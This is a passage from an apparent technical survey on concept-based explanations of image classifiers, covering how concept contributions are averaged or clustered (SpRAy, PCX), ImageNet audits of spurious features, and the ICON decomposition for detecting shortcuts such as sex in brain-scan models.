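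Averaging D's positive and negative contributions separately keeps it visible, giving +1.0 and −1.0. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026), which explains classifiers of tissue slides, averages all of a concept's contributions together before sorting the concepts into a positive and a negative profile, so D would appear in neither. A language model then turns the concepts whose average exceeds 0.0001 in size into one to three sentences, so D would be missing from the text too. The paper correctly calls its figures net contributions, but people who read only the sentences may not realise that positive and negative contributions can cancel out.

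Some summaries average concept activations rather than contributions. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) explains each class this way, using a random subset of its images. For *caterpillar*, the top concepts include "lush, green leaves" and "a lettuce", which plausibly describe where caterpillars sit but don't show what raises the score. The list also contains several near-synonyms for a green body, so each entry understates the concept they share.

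*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean where present. For each image, it applies Integrated Gradients to a layer's activations, keeps the positive values, and adds up those that match the concept's direction and lie where the concept appears in the picture. The global score is the average over 200 images of the class. These can be any zebra pictures for stripes, but only church interiors for pews and only exteriors for steeples. The score therefore measures how much pews matter in pictures that contain them, regardless of how many church pictures do. If a concept contributes nothing where it is absent, multiplying this score by the concept's frequency gives the ordinary mean (3.0 × 0.6 = 1.8 for A), so a summary that reports both numbers loses little information.

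Discarding negative values is worse, because it would make D look like mild support for the class. De Santis and colleagues also warn that their scores don't add up to the prediction, because concepts such as *car* and *wheel* overlap.

### Recovering separate strategies

To see that A and B belong to different images, one has to compare whole rows of the image table and group similar ones, because none of these averages shows it. Each group is a candidate strategy, meaning a mix of concepts the network may use to reach the class.

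Clustering explanations instead of averaging them predates most concept methods. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used pictures of ships to illustrate the problem with averaging heatmaps. A network may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails or bow, but the average heatmap highlights only the middle of the picture. Their method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), clusters the heatmaps instead.

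SpRAy first computes a heatmap for each image by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer in proportion to what each unit contributed. It then builds a graph that links images with similar heatmaps and calculates the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix. If the images formed k groups with no links between them, exactly k eigenvalues would be zero. Real groups are never that separate, but the number of small eigenvalues before a large gap suggests how many groups there are.

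Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that recognised horses in a standard photo collection. They found four strategies:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in portrait-format pictures
- a source tag in landscape-format pictures
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding

About a fifth of the horse pictures carried the tag. SpRAy also revealed that a neural network used the padding at the image border as a cue for aeroplanes. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

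Two of the four horse strategies involve the same tag, which appears in a different place in portrait and landscape pictures. Heatmaps record where the evidence is, so they treat the two cases as different. A concept profile should group both under one concept, provided the concept direction doesn't depend on position.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) scaled SpRAy to many classes by ranking the classes on their eigenvalue gaps, so that an analyst can start with those whose strategies are most distinct. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied SpRAy to brain scans and averaged the heatmaps within each cluster. Averaging is much safer after clustering because the images in a cluster resemble one another.

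Fel and colleagues, who sorted the espresso images by concept, compared images by their concept profiles (the importance of each concept in an image) instead of their heatmaps. They found the concepts by running NMF on the last layer of a ResNet50 and calculated their importance with Integrated Gradients. They then arranged the images in two dimensions with UMAP, which places similar profiles close together, and coloured each image by its most important concept. For *zucchini*, the groups were zucchini in a vegetable garden, the flower, slices, the spotted skin, and stacked zucchini.

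Two numbers summarize each concept. Prevalence is the share of images in which it is the most important concept, and reliability is the network's accuracy on those images. For *lemon*, the texture of the peel had a prevalence of 90%. A concept described as a pile of round, yellow objects had a reliability of only 40%.

Prevalence can also be zero for a concept that supports the class in every image, as it is for C in the 100-image example, where A has a prevalence of 60% and B has 40%. Low reliability is hard to interpret. Images of lemon piles may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as other fruit in the frame, so the concept's 40% reliability doesn't show that the concept itself misleads the network.

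### Prototypes, and how many to ask for

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, fit a statistical model to the profiles. Their method is called PCX, for prototypical concept-based explanations. It treats each channel of a layer as a concept and uses LRP to calculate the concept's relevance to the prediction. The profiles ν of a class then follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions:

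p(ν) = Σᵢ λᵢ N(ν; μᵢ, Σᵢ).

Each Gaussian stands for one strategy. Its mean μᵢ is the prototype, λᵢ is its share of the class, and the covariance matrix Σᵢ describes how the profiles vary around the prototype. Since a prototype is an average and may not match any real image, PCX illustrates it with the closest training image.

PCX also uses the mixture to check new predictions. It assigns a new profile to the most likely prototype, then subtracts that prototype from the profile. The difference shows which concepts the network used more or less than usual. In one flamingo picture, water influenced the prediction more than usual and the colour red less. If the profile is unlikely under every prototype of the class, PCX flags the prediction as an outlier.

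Dreyer and colleagues tested whether the prototypes could separate known groups. They fitted eight prototypes to eight related animal classes, such as different cats, and assigned new images to the prototypes. With LRP relevances, PCX assigned 56%, 67% and 71% of the images correctly on VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet. With average activations, it assigned 25%, 42% and 36% correctly, and guessing would give 12.5%. This is good evidence for clustering contributions rather than activations. It is weaker evidence that PCX finds the real strategies within a class, because the test used class labels in place of those strategies.

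The analyst has to choose how many prototypes to use. In one setting, the class *carton* had an outlying cluster of pictures of cats sitting in boxes, where cat features raised the carton score. With more prototypes, these pictures got their own prototype. Using more prototypes generally separated groups better, but the prototypes were less stable when refitted on different subsets of the data. Classes with few images are a particular problem because their covariance estimates become unreliable.

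Choosing the wrong number of clusters can give a misleading summary, as the 100-image example shows. If D is positive in half of the A images and half of the B images, there are four distinct profiles. An analyst who expects two strategies might run k-means with two clusters. K-means minimises the squared distance from each image to the centre of its cluster. This distance averages 4.0 if the clusters separate A from B and 3.66 if they separate positive from negative D, so k-means splits the images by D. Both clusters then have means of 1.8 for A and 1.0 for B, a combination that no image has. With four clusters, k-means recovers all four profiles exactly.

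The same question arises with *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026), in which Heydari, Said and colleagues extended PCX from classifiers to a YOLOv6 network that detects cars in drone photographs of a flood. They trained the network to find cars of any kind, and report that it developed four strategies, one each for white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars.

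The blurry cars made up 11% of the training examples. Their profile pointed in almost the opposite direction from the average car's (cosine similarity −0.98), and Heydari and colleagues suggest treating detections of this type as less reliable. In another case, the network mistook a roof window for a white car. PCX flagged the detection because a concept for the side windows of white vehicles had an unusually large influence.

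The researchers chose to use four groups, so the result doesn't show that the detector has exactly four ways of finding a car. They also took the profiles from the network's first stage, the stem, where one would expect groups based on colour. A later layer might well group the cars differently. It seems safer to read the four groups as types of car that differ in their early visual features than as four separate ways of detecting a car. The outlier warning is probably the more useful result, although the roof window is a single example.

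### How far to trust the clusters

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) contains the most direct test of whether SpRAy finds groups known to exist. Delzer and Bender trained ResNet18 classifiers on small datasets in which an irrelevant property, such as background brightness, nearly always matched the class. In most of the datasets, the smallest groups had just 10 of 1,000 images. The task was to identify which images had the property.

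SpRAy grouped images almost perfectly by the brightness of a plain background, but much less accurately by the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces. Only 6 of the 30 non-smiling faces it assigned to the bold-watermark group belonged there. Delzer and Bender couldn't obtain usable groups by gender when the task was to recognise blond hair.

They also had to outline most of the clusters by hand on a two-dimensional map, because automatic clustering almost never worked. They knew what they were looking for, which an analyst in practice wouldn't. UMAP tended to break the largest group into several pieces, which such an analyst could easily take for separate strategies.

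Some of the apparent failures may have revealed cues that the networks really used. In the blond-hair dataset, the clusters often followed the background colour, and in a set of tissue images they followed a black bar across some of the pictures. There were no labels to check these cues against. Groups of 10 images are also an unusually hard test, and the study examined SpRAy rather than clusters of learned concept profiles. Still, clusters are best treated as suggestions about where to look, and failing to find a separate strategy is weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

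### From one class to the whole model

When classes share a set of concepts, each row of the class-by-concept table lists the concepts behind one class, and each column lists the classes that one concept affects. Doumanoglou and colleagues present the same kind of information in diagrams that connect concepts to classes.

Averaging the columns as well would give a single ranking for the model, but the largest entry in a column and the number of classes above some threshold are more informative. With 1,000 classes, a concept that adds 2.0 to one class and nothing to the others would have a mean of only 0.002. If a concept supports some classes and counts against others, its scores can cancel out, as D's did.

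Large entries can also be irrelevant, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. A concept that adds 2 to every class's logit changes no probability. One can correct for this by subtracting, in each image, the concept's average contribution over all classes before any other averaging. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, make a similar correction in their heatmaps to suppress regions that support many classes equally.

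Comparing rows shows which classes the network treats alike. For VGG16, Dreyer and colleagues calculated one prototype for each of the first 20 ImageNet classes and compared the prototypes by cosine similarity. Fish and birds formed visible blocks. The brambling and the robin, two birds with orange-brown plumage, had a similarity of 80%. A grey-and-white spotted texture counted towards *brambling*, and a combination of brown, white and black patches counted towards *robin*.

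*Decompose the Model*, by Kim and colleagues, applies a shared set of concepts to many layers of a ResNet50. They took one patch embedding per layer from each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They gave patches that contributed more to the output a higher chance of being chosen, because a uniformly random choice would have produced mostly sky and grass. They then clustered each layer's embeddings into eight times as many concepts as the layer has channels.

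To connect the concepts, they generalised Integrated Gradients so that the target can be a concept in a later layer as well as a class. The influence of concept q in one layer on concept t in a later layer is

GIG(q → t) = Σₚ uₚq ∫₀¹ ∂gₜ(α)/∂uₚq dα.

Here uₚq is the factor of concept q at position p, and α scales all the earlier layer's concepts from zero to their actual values. The function gₜ adds up how far the later layer's embeddings lie along concept t. Replacing gₜ with the predicted probability of a class gives concept q's relevance to that class.

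The results form a graph that runs from simple shapes to classes. One concept, which the researchers call "round head", contributes to the class *junco*, a small bird, although the picture that matches it best shows a girl's head. A method that learned concepts only from junco pictures could not have shown that the network uses the same direction for people.

"Dataset-wide" here describes the set of concepts, not the scores. The factors uₚq come from one image, so each GIG value explains only that image, and summarising the dataset again requires a rule for averaging them. The test of the connections was limited to 20 images and a weak baseline. Removing the highest-scoring concepts weakened the target concept faster than removing random ones. The same group's 2026 paper compared several ways of scoring the connections and found Integrated Gradients the most faithful. It also extended the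 approach to vision transformers and traced the main routes through the concepts for correct predictions, mistakes and deliberately manipulated images.

*Cluster Paths* (2025) summarises such routes more crudely, by clustering the activations at four layers of a vision transformer and describing each image as the sequence of clusters it passes through. According to the paper, a modest number of sequences dominate the network's decisions on ImageNet. The most important concepts it names, with help from a language model, are hair highlights, warm orange hues, dark backgrounds, yellow hues, pink hues and black backgrounds. This list seems far too coarse to explain how a network distinguishes 1,000 classes.

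### Concepts behind confusions

To find out why a network confuses classes P and Q, one can average each concept's contribution to the difference between their logits over the images of P that the network labels Q. In single-image examples from Fel and colleagues, the network classified an orange as a lemon because of the texture of the peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape.

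*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool for such errors and distinguishes two causes. If the training pictures show dogs on grass much more often than cats on grass, the network may learn a *misleading* association and label a cat on a lawn as a dog. If the training set contains no black cats, the association between black fur and cats is *missing*. The tool shows different kinds of confusion side by side, so an analyst can spot a pattern that occurs in only one of them, mark examples of it and test it as a concept. The tool separately measures how strongly the concept is associated with each class and how much the errors depend on it.

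A table of contributions is much better for finding misleading associations than missing ones. Grass, for example, would show up as a large positive contribution to *dog*. A missing association is a contribution that should be there but isn't, so readers will notice it only if they already expect it.

### Which images to include

All of these summaries also depend on the choice of images. A slight change to the 100-image example shows how much. Suppose the network misses 20 of the 40 images with B, and wrongly assigns 20 images of other classes to this class because they contain A.

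| Images included | A images | B images | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True members of the class | 60 | 40 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Images the network assigns to the class | 80 | 20 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Members it misses | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Images it wrongly includes | 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The network is the same in every row. Selecting images by true class shows how the network treats images of that class, while selecting by predicted class, as CRAFT does, shows what leads it to predict that class. In the third row, B has a high mean among the missed images, but it raises the correct class's score in all of them, so it didn't cause the errors. Something else must have raised another class's score even more.

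True labels add another complication because some of them are wrong. In ImageNet, PCX found prototypes for tigers in the class *tiger cat* and for buses in *passenger car*. Such a group reflects a mistake in the dataset, though the network may have learned it too.

Small samples can miss rare strategies. If 2% of a class's images have a watermark, a random sample of 50 images has a 36% chance of containing no watermarked images. With 200 images, the chance falls to about 2%.

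Combining scores over a new set of images can separate concepts that always occurred together in the original set. De Santis and colleagues trained networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, and stamped a matching letter (C, T or Z) on a share of the training pictures that ranged from none to all. They then calculated scores on 200 pictures per class with the wrong letter, so that the letter and the object indicated different classes.

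Accuracy on these pictures fell as the share of stamped training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, which now carried a T and which the networks mostly labelled as taxis. The scores for *cucumber* and for the letter T followed this change closely. TCAV, which counts only the sign of the effect, gave high scores to both letters and objects in most of these networks, so it couldn't show which mattered more.

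The network trained on fully stamped pictures did not use the letter Z and labelled anything without a C or a T as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly gave the Z a score close to zero. But it keeps only positive evidence from concepts that are present, so its scores alone could not have shown that the network used the absence of the other two letters.

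## Finding reliance on concepts irrelevant to the task

A class-by-concept table lists every concept that affects a class's score, whether or not it should. An analyst has to decide which of these concepts ought not to matter. That decision depends on what the classifier is for, so it can't be made by examining the network alone.

### Which concepts are irrelevant

A concept is task-irrelevant if changing it, and nothing else, would leave the correct label the same. The test concerns the correct label, not the network's output, so an analyst can apply it before looking at the network at all. It does need a stated task, because the answer often depends on it:

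| Concept | Task | Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | Name the animal | Erase the watermark | Same |
| Garden behind a hummingbird | Name the species in the picture | Swap the garden for a car park | Same |
| Garden behind a hummingbird | Name the species likely to visit this spot | Swap the garden for a car park | May differ |
| Rails under a freight car | Name the vehicle | Put the freight car on a road trailer | Same |
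| Rails beside a platform | Name the kind of place | Replace the rails with a road | Differs |
| Patient's sex | Find a trace of binge drinking in the brain | Compare a man and a woman who drink alike | Same |
| Patient's sex | Estimate the risk that a person binge-drinks | Compare a man and a woman | May differ |

A test of whether a concept is relevant has to consider swapping it as well as removing it. Hiding a hummingbird's bill doesn't change the species, but giving the bird a duck's bill would, so the bill is relevant. The bird feeder next to it is irrelevant because swapping it for something else wouldn't change the species.

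The watermark is the easy case. Rails are harder because freight cars almost always stand on them, though a freight car on a trailer is still a freight car. Sex is the hardest of the four because nobody can change it in a brain scan and keep the rest of the brain the same. The comparison has to be between different people, who may differ in other ways too.

### Whether stable context counts as evidence

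Calling rails irrelevant may seem too strict, because a person who sees a blurred box on rails in the distance will guess *freight car* and usually be right. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) concede in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that people also use context to become surer of a decision. For ImageNet classes such as *puck* and *balance beam*, the object is often missing from the cropped test picture, so a classifier that ignored the surroundings would classify fewer pictures correctly.

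A classifier that ignores context can lose strong evidence. Suppose rails appear in 95% of images of freight cars and 5% of images of lorries with similar containers. Seeing rails then multiplies the odds of *freight car* over *lorry* by 19.

The figure of 19 is specific to one collection of pictures. At a terminal where lorries park across the tracks, rails might appear under 95% of lorries and 95% of freight cars. The correct multiplier would then be 1, but the network would still use 19. Test pictures from the same source as the training pictures can't expose this error, because 19 is correct for them.

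Neuhaus and colleagues therefore grade features by their effect on the classifier. A feature is correlated with a class if it often appears with the object but does not guarantee that the object is present. It becomes spurious once the classifier associates it with the class, and harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. For example, rails are a harmful feature if the network labels an empty track *freight car*, but not if they only make it slightly more confident when a freight car is present.

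That standard seems reasonable for a general photo classifier, but it is too lenient for a medical model, which can reach a respectable accuracy by relying on the patient's sex without detecting any sign of the disease. The task determines which concepts are irrelevant, but whether to tolerate reliance on them depends on where people will use the model.

Harmful features also differ in whether they lower test accuracy. A network that labels an empty bird feeder *hummingbird* may lose no accuracy, because such pictures belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Water jets appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so networks label many fountains *fireboat*, which lowers test accuracy.

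### Reading a concept influence diagram

A concept influence diagram is one place to look for irrelevant concepts that a classifier may rely on. Doumanoglou and colleagues drew these diagrams for two networks, the ResNet18 that recognises scenes from Places365 and a ResNet50 that recognises actions from the Moments in Time dataset. Each diagram covers one class, such as *castle*, *corridor* or *waiting room* for the first network and *cooking*, *painting* or *typing* for the second. It links the class to at most ten concepts whose RCAV scores exceed 0.99 in absolute value, and separates those that raise the class probability from those that lower it.

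A concept passes the cut-off only if it raises the probability in almost every image. If a step along the concept direction raises the probability in a share p of the images and lowers it in the rest, the score is 2p − 1, so p has to exceed 99.5%. A concept that raises the probability in 90% of the images scores only 0.8 and doesn't appear, however large its effect. The cap of ten is also low, given that the method learned 512 directions for ResNet18 and 2,048 for ResNet50. So if a watermark doesn't appear in a diagram, that is very weak evidence that the network ignores it.

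A diagram also doesn't show which concepts are relevant to the task. A keyboard is relevant to *typing*, because swapping it for a piano changes the action. But a kitchen is irrelevant to *cooking*, because people also cook over campfires and an empty kitchen shows nobody cooking. Both concepts could appear in a diagram with the same score.

Suppose *airplane* appears among the concepts that raise the classifier's output for *waiting room*. Doumanoglou and colleagues offer three explanations for such odd entries: the classifier really is sensitive to the concept, the effect is negligible, or the concept has the wrong label. Each explanation calls for a different check, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

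At the last layer, multiplying the coefficient v · s by the range that the concept factor covers in real images gives the size of the effect. With a coefficient of 0.01 and a range of 5, the airplane concept can change the *waiting room* logit by at most 0.05. If the logits of the top two classes typically differ by 2, that will almost never change a prediction, and the entry can be dropped.

To check the label, one looks at the detector's IoU and precision on images not used to name it, and then at the crops where it fires. Doumanoglou and colleagues mention a low IoU as a warning sign, and a name needs an IoU of only 0.04 to be accepted. If the supposed airplane detector mostly fires on rows of seats, the entry is no longer odd.

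One can test whether the classifier is really sensitive to airplanes by collecting pictures that show airplanes but no waiting room and comparing their *waiting room* scores with those of similar pictures without airplanes. Recording the other logits also helps, because RCAV measures probability, and airplanes could raise the probability of *waiting room* just by lowering the logit of another class, such as *bus station*.

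Even if the airplane concept does affect predictions of the waiting room class, the effect may reflect ordinary context, because airport waiting rooms often look out on airplanes. Airplanes are still irrelevant to the task, since a waiting room that overlooks a car park is still a waiting room.

### The large ImageNet audits

Systematic searches for irrelevant concepts in ImageNet began a few years before these diagrams. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) divided visual features into core features, which are always part of the object, and spurious ones, which tend to accompany it. They used individual neurons instead of learning directions. The neurons came from the last hidden layer of an adversarially robust ResNet50, a network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input. Single neurons in such a network often respond to things that people recognise.

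For each class, the researchers multiplied each neuron's average activation by its weight for that class and kept the five neurons with the largest products. Five online workers then looked at the images that activated each neuron most, with heatmaps, and judged whether the neuron responded to the main object or to something spurious, either a separate object or the background. The study covered 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs. A majority of workers judged 160 pairs spurious, and 93 classes had at least one such pair.

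Singla and Feizi added noise to the spurious or the core regions of the images to test whether ordinary networks used these features. For the class *drake*, noise in any one spurious region cut a standard ResNet50's accuracy by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% for any one core region. Across four standard networks, they found no significant difference between the effects of noise in the two kinds of region.

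*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the audit to all 1,000 classes. It counted 630 spurious combinations in 357 classes, and in 15 classes all five neurons were spurious. Because the judgements were based on only five pictures per neuron, the paper tested them on many more. They held for 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones.

Selecting neurons by their average contribution can overlook concepts that contribute strongly but only in some images, as in the 100-image example. A bird feeder that adds 4 to the logit in 15% of hummingbird pictures has an average contribution of 0.6, so it ranks well below a feature that adds 1.5 in every picture. Ranking by variance reverses the order, because the feeder's contribution has a variance of 0.15 × 0.85 × 4² = 2.04 and the constant feature's variance is zero.

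For their audit, Neuhaus and colleagues multiplied the pooled embedding entry by entry with the class vector, which gives a list of numbers that add up to the logit (apart from a constant). They ran PCA on these lists within each class. Each component contributes a definite amount to the logit, and components with high variance tend to pick out subgroups of the training pictures. For hummingbirds, one component corresponded to a bird feeder, visible in 15% of the pictures, and another to parts of a feeder, visible in a further 15%.

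For each of the 128 components with the most variance, the researchers generated an artificial image that maximised the component's contribution, starting from plain grey. For each class, they kept the ten images that the network assigned to it most confidently. A machine-learning researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated image mainly showed something other than the class object, the top five training pictures consistently contained that thing, and the heatmaps mostly missed the object. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. After a second person removed doubtful cases, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes.

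The most convincing part of the study uses real photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Neuhaus and colleagues searched the nine million pictures in OpenImages and found 179 such pictures for *freight car*, including graffiti on walls, and 77 for *hummingbird*, many showing red flowers. They added pictures of feeders from Flickr. Four networks, three of them ordinary ones, all classified every picture as the missing object. Two pictures showed bees on the feeder, and the networks still classified them as *hummingbird*, although *bee* is also an ImageNet class.

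These pictures show that the error happens, but not how often. The search kept only pictures that the networks misclassified, so the share of all graffiti that they label as a freight car could be small.

A larger collection called Spurious ImageNet, with 75 pictures for each of 100 spurious features, lets researchers compare networks. A network's score is the probability that it gives a real picture of the class a higher class probability than a picture showing only the spurious feature. A perfect network would score 1, and one that couldn't tell the two kinds of picture apart would score 0.5.

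| Network | Training data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 0.931 |

ImageNet-21k is a larger dataset with separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus. Training on it helped, presumably because the classifier then has a correct label for a feeder as an alternative to *hummingbird*. The robust network's low score partly reflects the design, since the pictures were selected using that network's own components.

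Both audits depend on people recognising something in a picture, which must be partly why the most memorable findings, such as graffiti and feeders, are things with clear outlines. Singla and Feizi point out that their method may miss signals with no particular location, such as a person's gender or race.

### Concepts with high weight and low co-occurrence

Chen, Li and Peng (2026) try to flag suspect features without having a person judge each one. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, they study vision transformers with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE rebuilds the activations of one layer, while the transcoder approximates the calculations of the transformer's MLP blocks, which process each patch separately. It turns each block's input into a few active concepts and predicts the block's output from the concepts active in that layer and all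 earlier ones.

A concept s in an early layer can therefore write to several later layers, where a concept t may read what it wrote. The weight of the connection is

w(s → t) = (sum of the directions that s writes to the layers between s and t) · (the direction that t reads).

This is the product of an encoding direction and a decoding direction, and computing it requires no images once the transcoder is trained. Chen and colleagues call the resulting network of concepts a global concept circuit.

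Some large weights are meaningless, because the two concepts are hardly ever active together. Chen and colleagues correct for this by multiplying w by the share of cases in which both are active. They tested the correction on 50 ImageNet classes by replacing the ten concepts with the highest weights by their average activations and measuring accuracy:

| Concepts replaced | CLIP | DINO | Supervised ViT |
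|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Ten at random | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Top ten by co-activation only | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Top ten by raw weight | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Top ten by corrected weight | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

In all three networks, removing the concepts with the highest corrected weights hurt performance the most, so the corrected weights reflect which concepts the networks use.

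The method searches for spurious concepts by first finding the concept that most influences a class's logit. It then compares each earlier concept's weight with how often that concept is active in pictures of the class. The pictures come from ImageNet, LVIS and Visual Genome, so that the result doesn't depend on the biases of a single dataset. Chen and colleagues call concepts with high co-occurrence causal if their weight is high and non-discriminative if it is low. Concepts with high weight and low co-occurrence are suspected of being spurious.

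They report results for two classes on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The method flagged graffiti for *freight car* and a bird feeder for *hummingbird*, the same features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found with a different method and a different network. The agreement is encouraging, but two classes whose irrelevant features were already known give little evidence of how many relevant concepts the method would wrongly flag in the other 998.

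There is some reason to expect false alarms. The paper uses "global weight" for values both before and after the correction for co-activation. Suppose a feeder has a raw weight of 2 and is active in 15% of hummingbird pictures, while a bill has a raw weight of 1 and is active in 90%. The feeder has the higher raw weight, but after the correction it has 0.3 and the bill 0.9. Searching by corrected weight would therefore tend to miss rare concepts, which are the ones the search is meant to find. Searching by raw weight would pick out connections between concepts that are seldom active together, which is where Chen and colleagues expect meaningless connections.

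Low co-occurrence with a class also doesn't reliably show that a concept is irrelevant to it. Rails appear in most pictures of freight cars, so if the network gave them a high weight, the method would classify them as causal. A rare but genuine type of freight car would look spurious. The method is suited to finding concepts that occasionally accompany a class and influence it heavily, but a person still has to judge whether each one is irrelevant. Chen and colleagues note that somebody has to interpret the concepts, that the transcoder reflects the transformer's attention only indirectly, and that the circuits don't fully capture causal relations.

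### Checking annotated concepts with ICON

Sex, age and scanner settings cannot be outlined in an image, so checking whether a classifier relies on them requires a different approach. Hospitals and research cohorts often record these concepts, and an analyst can use the records. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) starts from an auditing dataset, a set of images outside the training data with such annotations.

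ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the outcome that the network is meant to predict. Rane and colleagues argue that testing whether each concept is decodable from a late layer is misleading, because the result also depends on correlations in the auditing dataset. If a network uses sex, and sex correlates with income, a readout for income will succeed too.

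The method works in two steps. The first uses partial least squares to find one weighted combination of the concepts and one of the activations that have the greatest covariance with each other. It then subtracts what this pair accounts for and repeats the search on the remainder, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

The second step divides the explained variation among the original concepts. For each pair of combinations, ICON ranks the concepts by their weight and adds them to a regression one at a time. Each concept gets credit only for what it explains beyond the concepts ahead of it. The final shares satisfy

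sum of all concept and outcome shares + unexplained share = 1,

so they are comparable between layers, which separate readouts for each concept are not.

Suppose a network's output depends on a microscope artifact, with a correlation of 0.9, and on no other listed concept. In the auditing dataset, a timestamp correlates with the artifact at 0.8, so it correlates with the output at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Alone, the artifact explains 81% of the output's variance and the timestamp explains 52%. ICON adds the artifact first and assigns it 81%. The timestamp explains nothing further, so it gets 0%, and 19% remains unexplained.

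This rule can also hide a concept. Suppose the output is the plain sum of the same two concepts, so that the network uses both equally. The one with the slightly larger weight goes first and gets 90%, because it is also credited with everything the two share, and the other gets 10%. Rane and colleagues describe the rule as a convention that suits screening, where false alarms are the main worry. If a concept correlates strongly with a high-scoring one, a low share is not good evidence that the network hardly uses it.

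They first tested ICON on simulated images where they knew the true importance of 100 concepts. Only 15 of these affected the images, and each method received a random selection of 30. The error ranges from 0 (perfect recovery) to 1 (complete disagreement). ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives in each layer. At the final logit, a standard regression measure was marginally better (0.14 against 0.15). ICON's results levelled off at about 250 annotated images, while the closest alternative needed about 5,000 to match them.

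#### The planted microscope

The skin-cancer test used the ISIC2019 photographs and VGG16. Rane and colleagues removed all pictures with a natural microscope border, then pasted artificial borders into some of the melanoma pictures. They trained ten networks, with the share of melanoma pictures given a border ranging from 0% to 90%. The concept list contained nine artifacts, and the nine diagnoses were the outcome.

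They audited all ten networks on the same pictures, with the microscope in 10% of the melanomas. The importance ICON assigned to the microscope in the final logits rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43% for the most affected one. The microscope was present in the early layers of both the clean network and one trained with a 40% share. The clean network filtered it out in later layers, while in the affected network it remained important up to the logits. Following a concept through the layers therefore helps show whether a network uses the concept or only detects it.

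The next test kept the clean network but changed the auditing images to raise the correlation between microscope and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. The microscope artifact was absent from the network's training data, so its importance should have stayed at zero. ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers throughout, while the linear readout's score reached 12%. A similar test added a timestamp that was absent from every network's training data and made it co-occur with the microscope. ICON's score again stayed below 1%. TCAV scores varied between 0.5% and 11% along a filter and stayed near 9% along Pahde and colleagues' pattern-based vector.

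The 43% is a share of the variation in the logits that the artifacts and diagnoses explain together, not of all the variation. About 55% of the total was unexplained in the clean network, and about 42% in the network with a 40% share. It is also a little unfair to count every TCAV score above zero as a false alarm, because a network can respond by accident to an artifact it has never seen. Such a response would be reliance, though not a learned shortcut, and a step along the artifact's direction would reveal it.

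A concept's importance figure differs from the accuracy lost when the concept is removed. Taking the microscope out of the test pictures lowered accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points for the network with a 40% share, and by 7.0 points for the one with 90%. These losses are averages over all the diagnoses, so a large loss on melanoma alone would look small.

#### Binge drinking and sex

Brain scans can predict binge drinking in adolescents to some extent. Rane and colleagues tried the same with middle-aged and older participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. They compared people who reported binge drinking at least weekly with those who reported never doing so. A network trained on the scans was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This looks like modest evidence that drinking is detectable in the brain.

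The ICON audit covered 30 annotated concepts. The share explained by sex grew steadily from the earliest layer to the output, where it was larger than any other concept's. Once ICON accounted for sex, the drinking label explained essentially nothing more. A linear readout also ranked sex highly, but it gave weight to the drinking label, body mass index and past addiction too, so it didn't settle whether the network had detected a genuine sign of drinking.

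The researchers then trained a new network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so its advantage over guessing was about a third of the original network's.

A rough calculation supports the same conclusion. Sex and binge drinking had a correlation of 0.23 in the original sample, and both variables were split almost evenly, so predicting binge drinking from sex alone would be right about (1 + 0.23)/2 = 61.5% of the time. The network did no better than this rule, which would use the brain only to infer sex.

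The drop after retraining shows how little accuracy is available without the correlation. It is only indirect evidence of what the first network did, because retraining produces a different network. Running the first network on the balanced sample would have tested this more directly. Still, together with the ICON result and the calculation above, the drop makes a strong case that the first network used sex as a shortcut. The remaining 3.3 points could come from a faint trace of drinking or from another concept that nobody has identified.

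#### A model with no obvious shortcut

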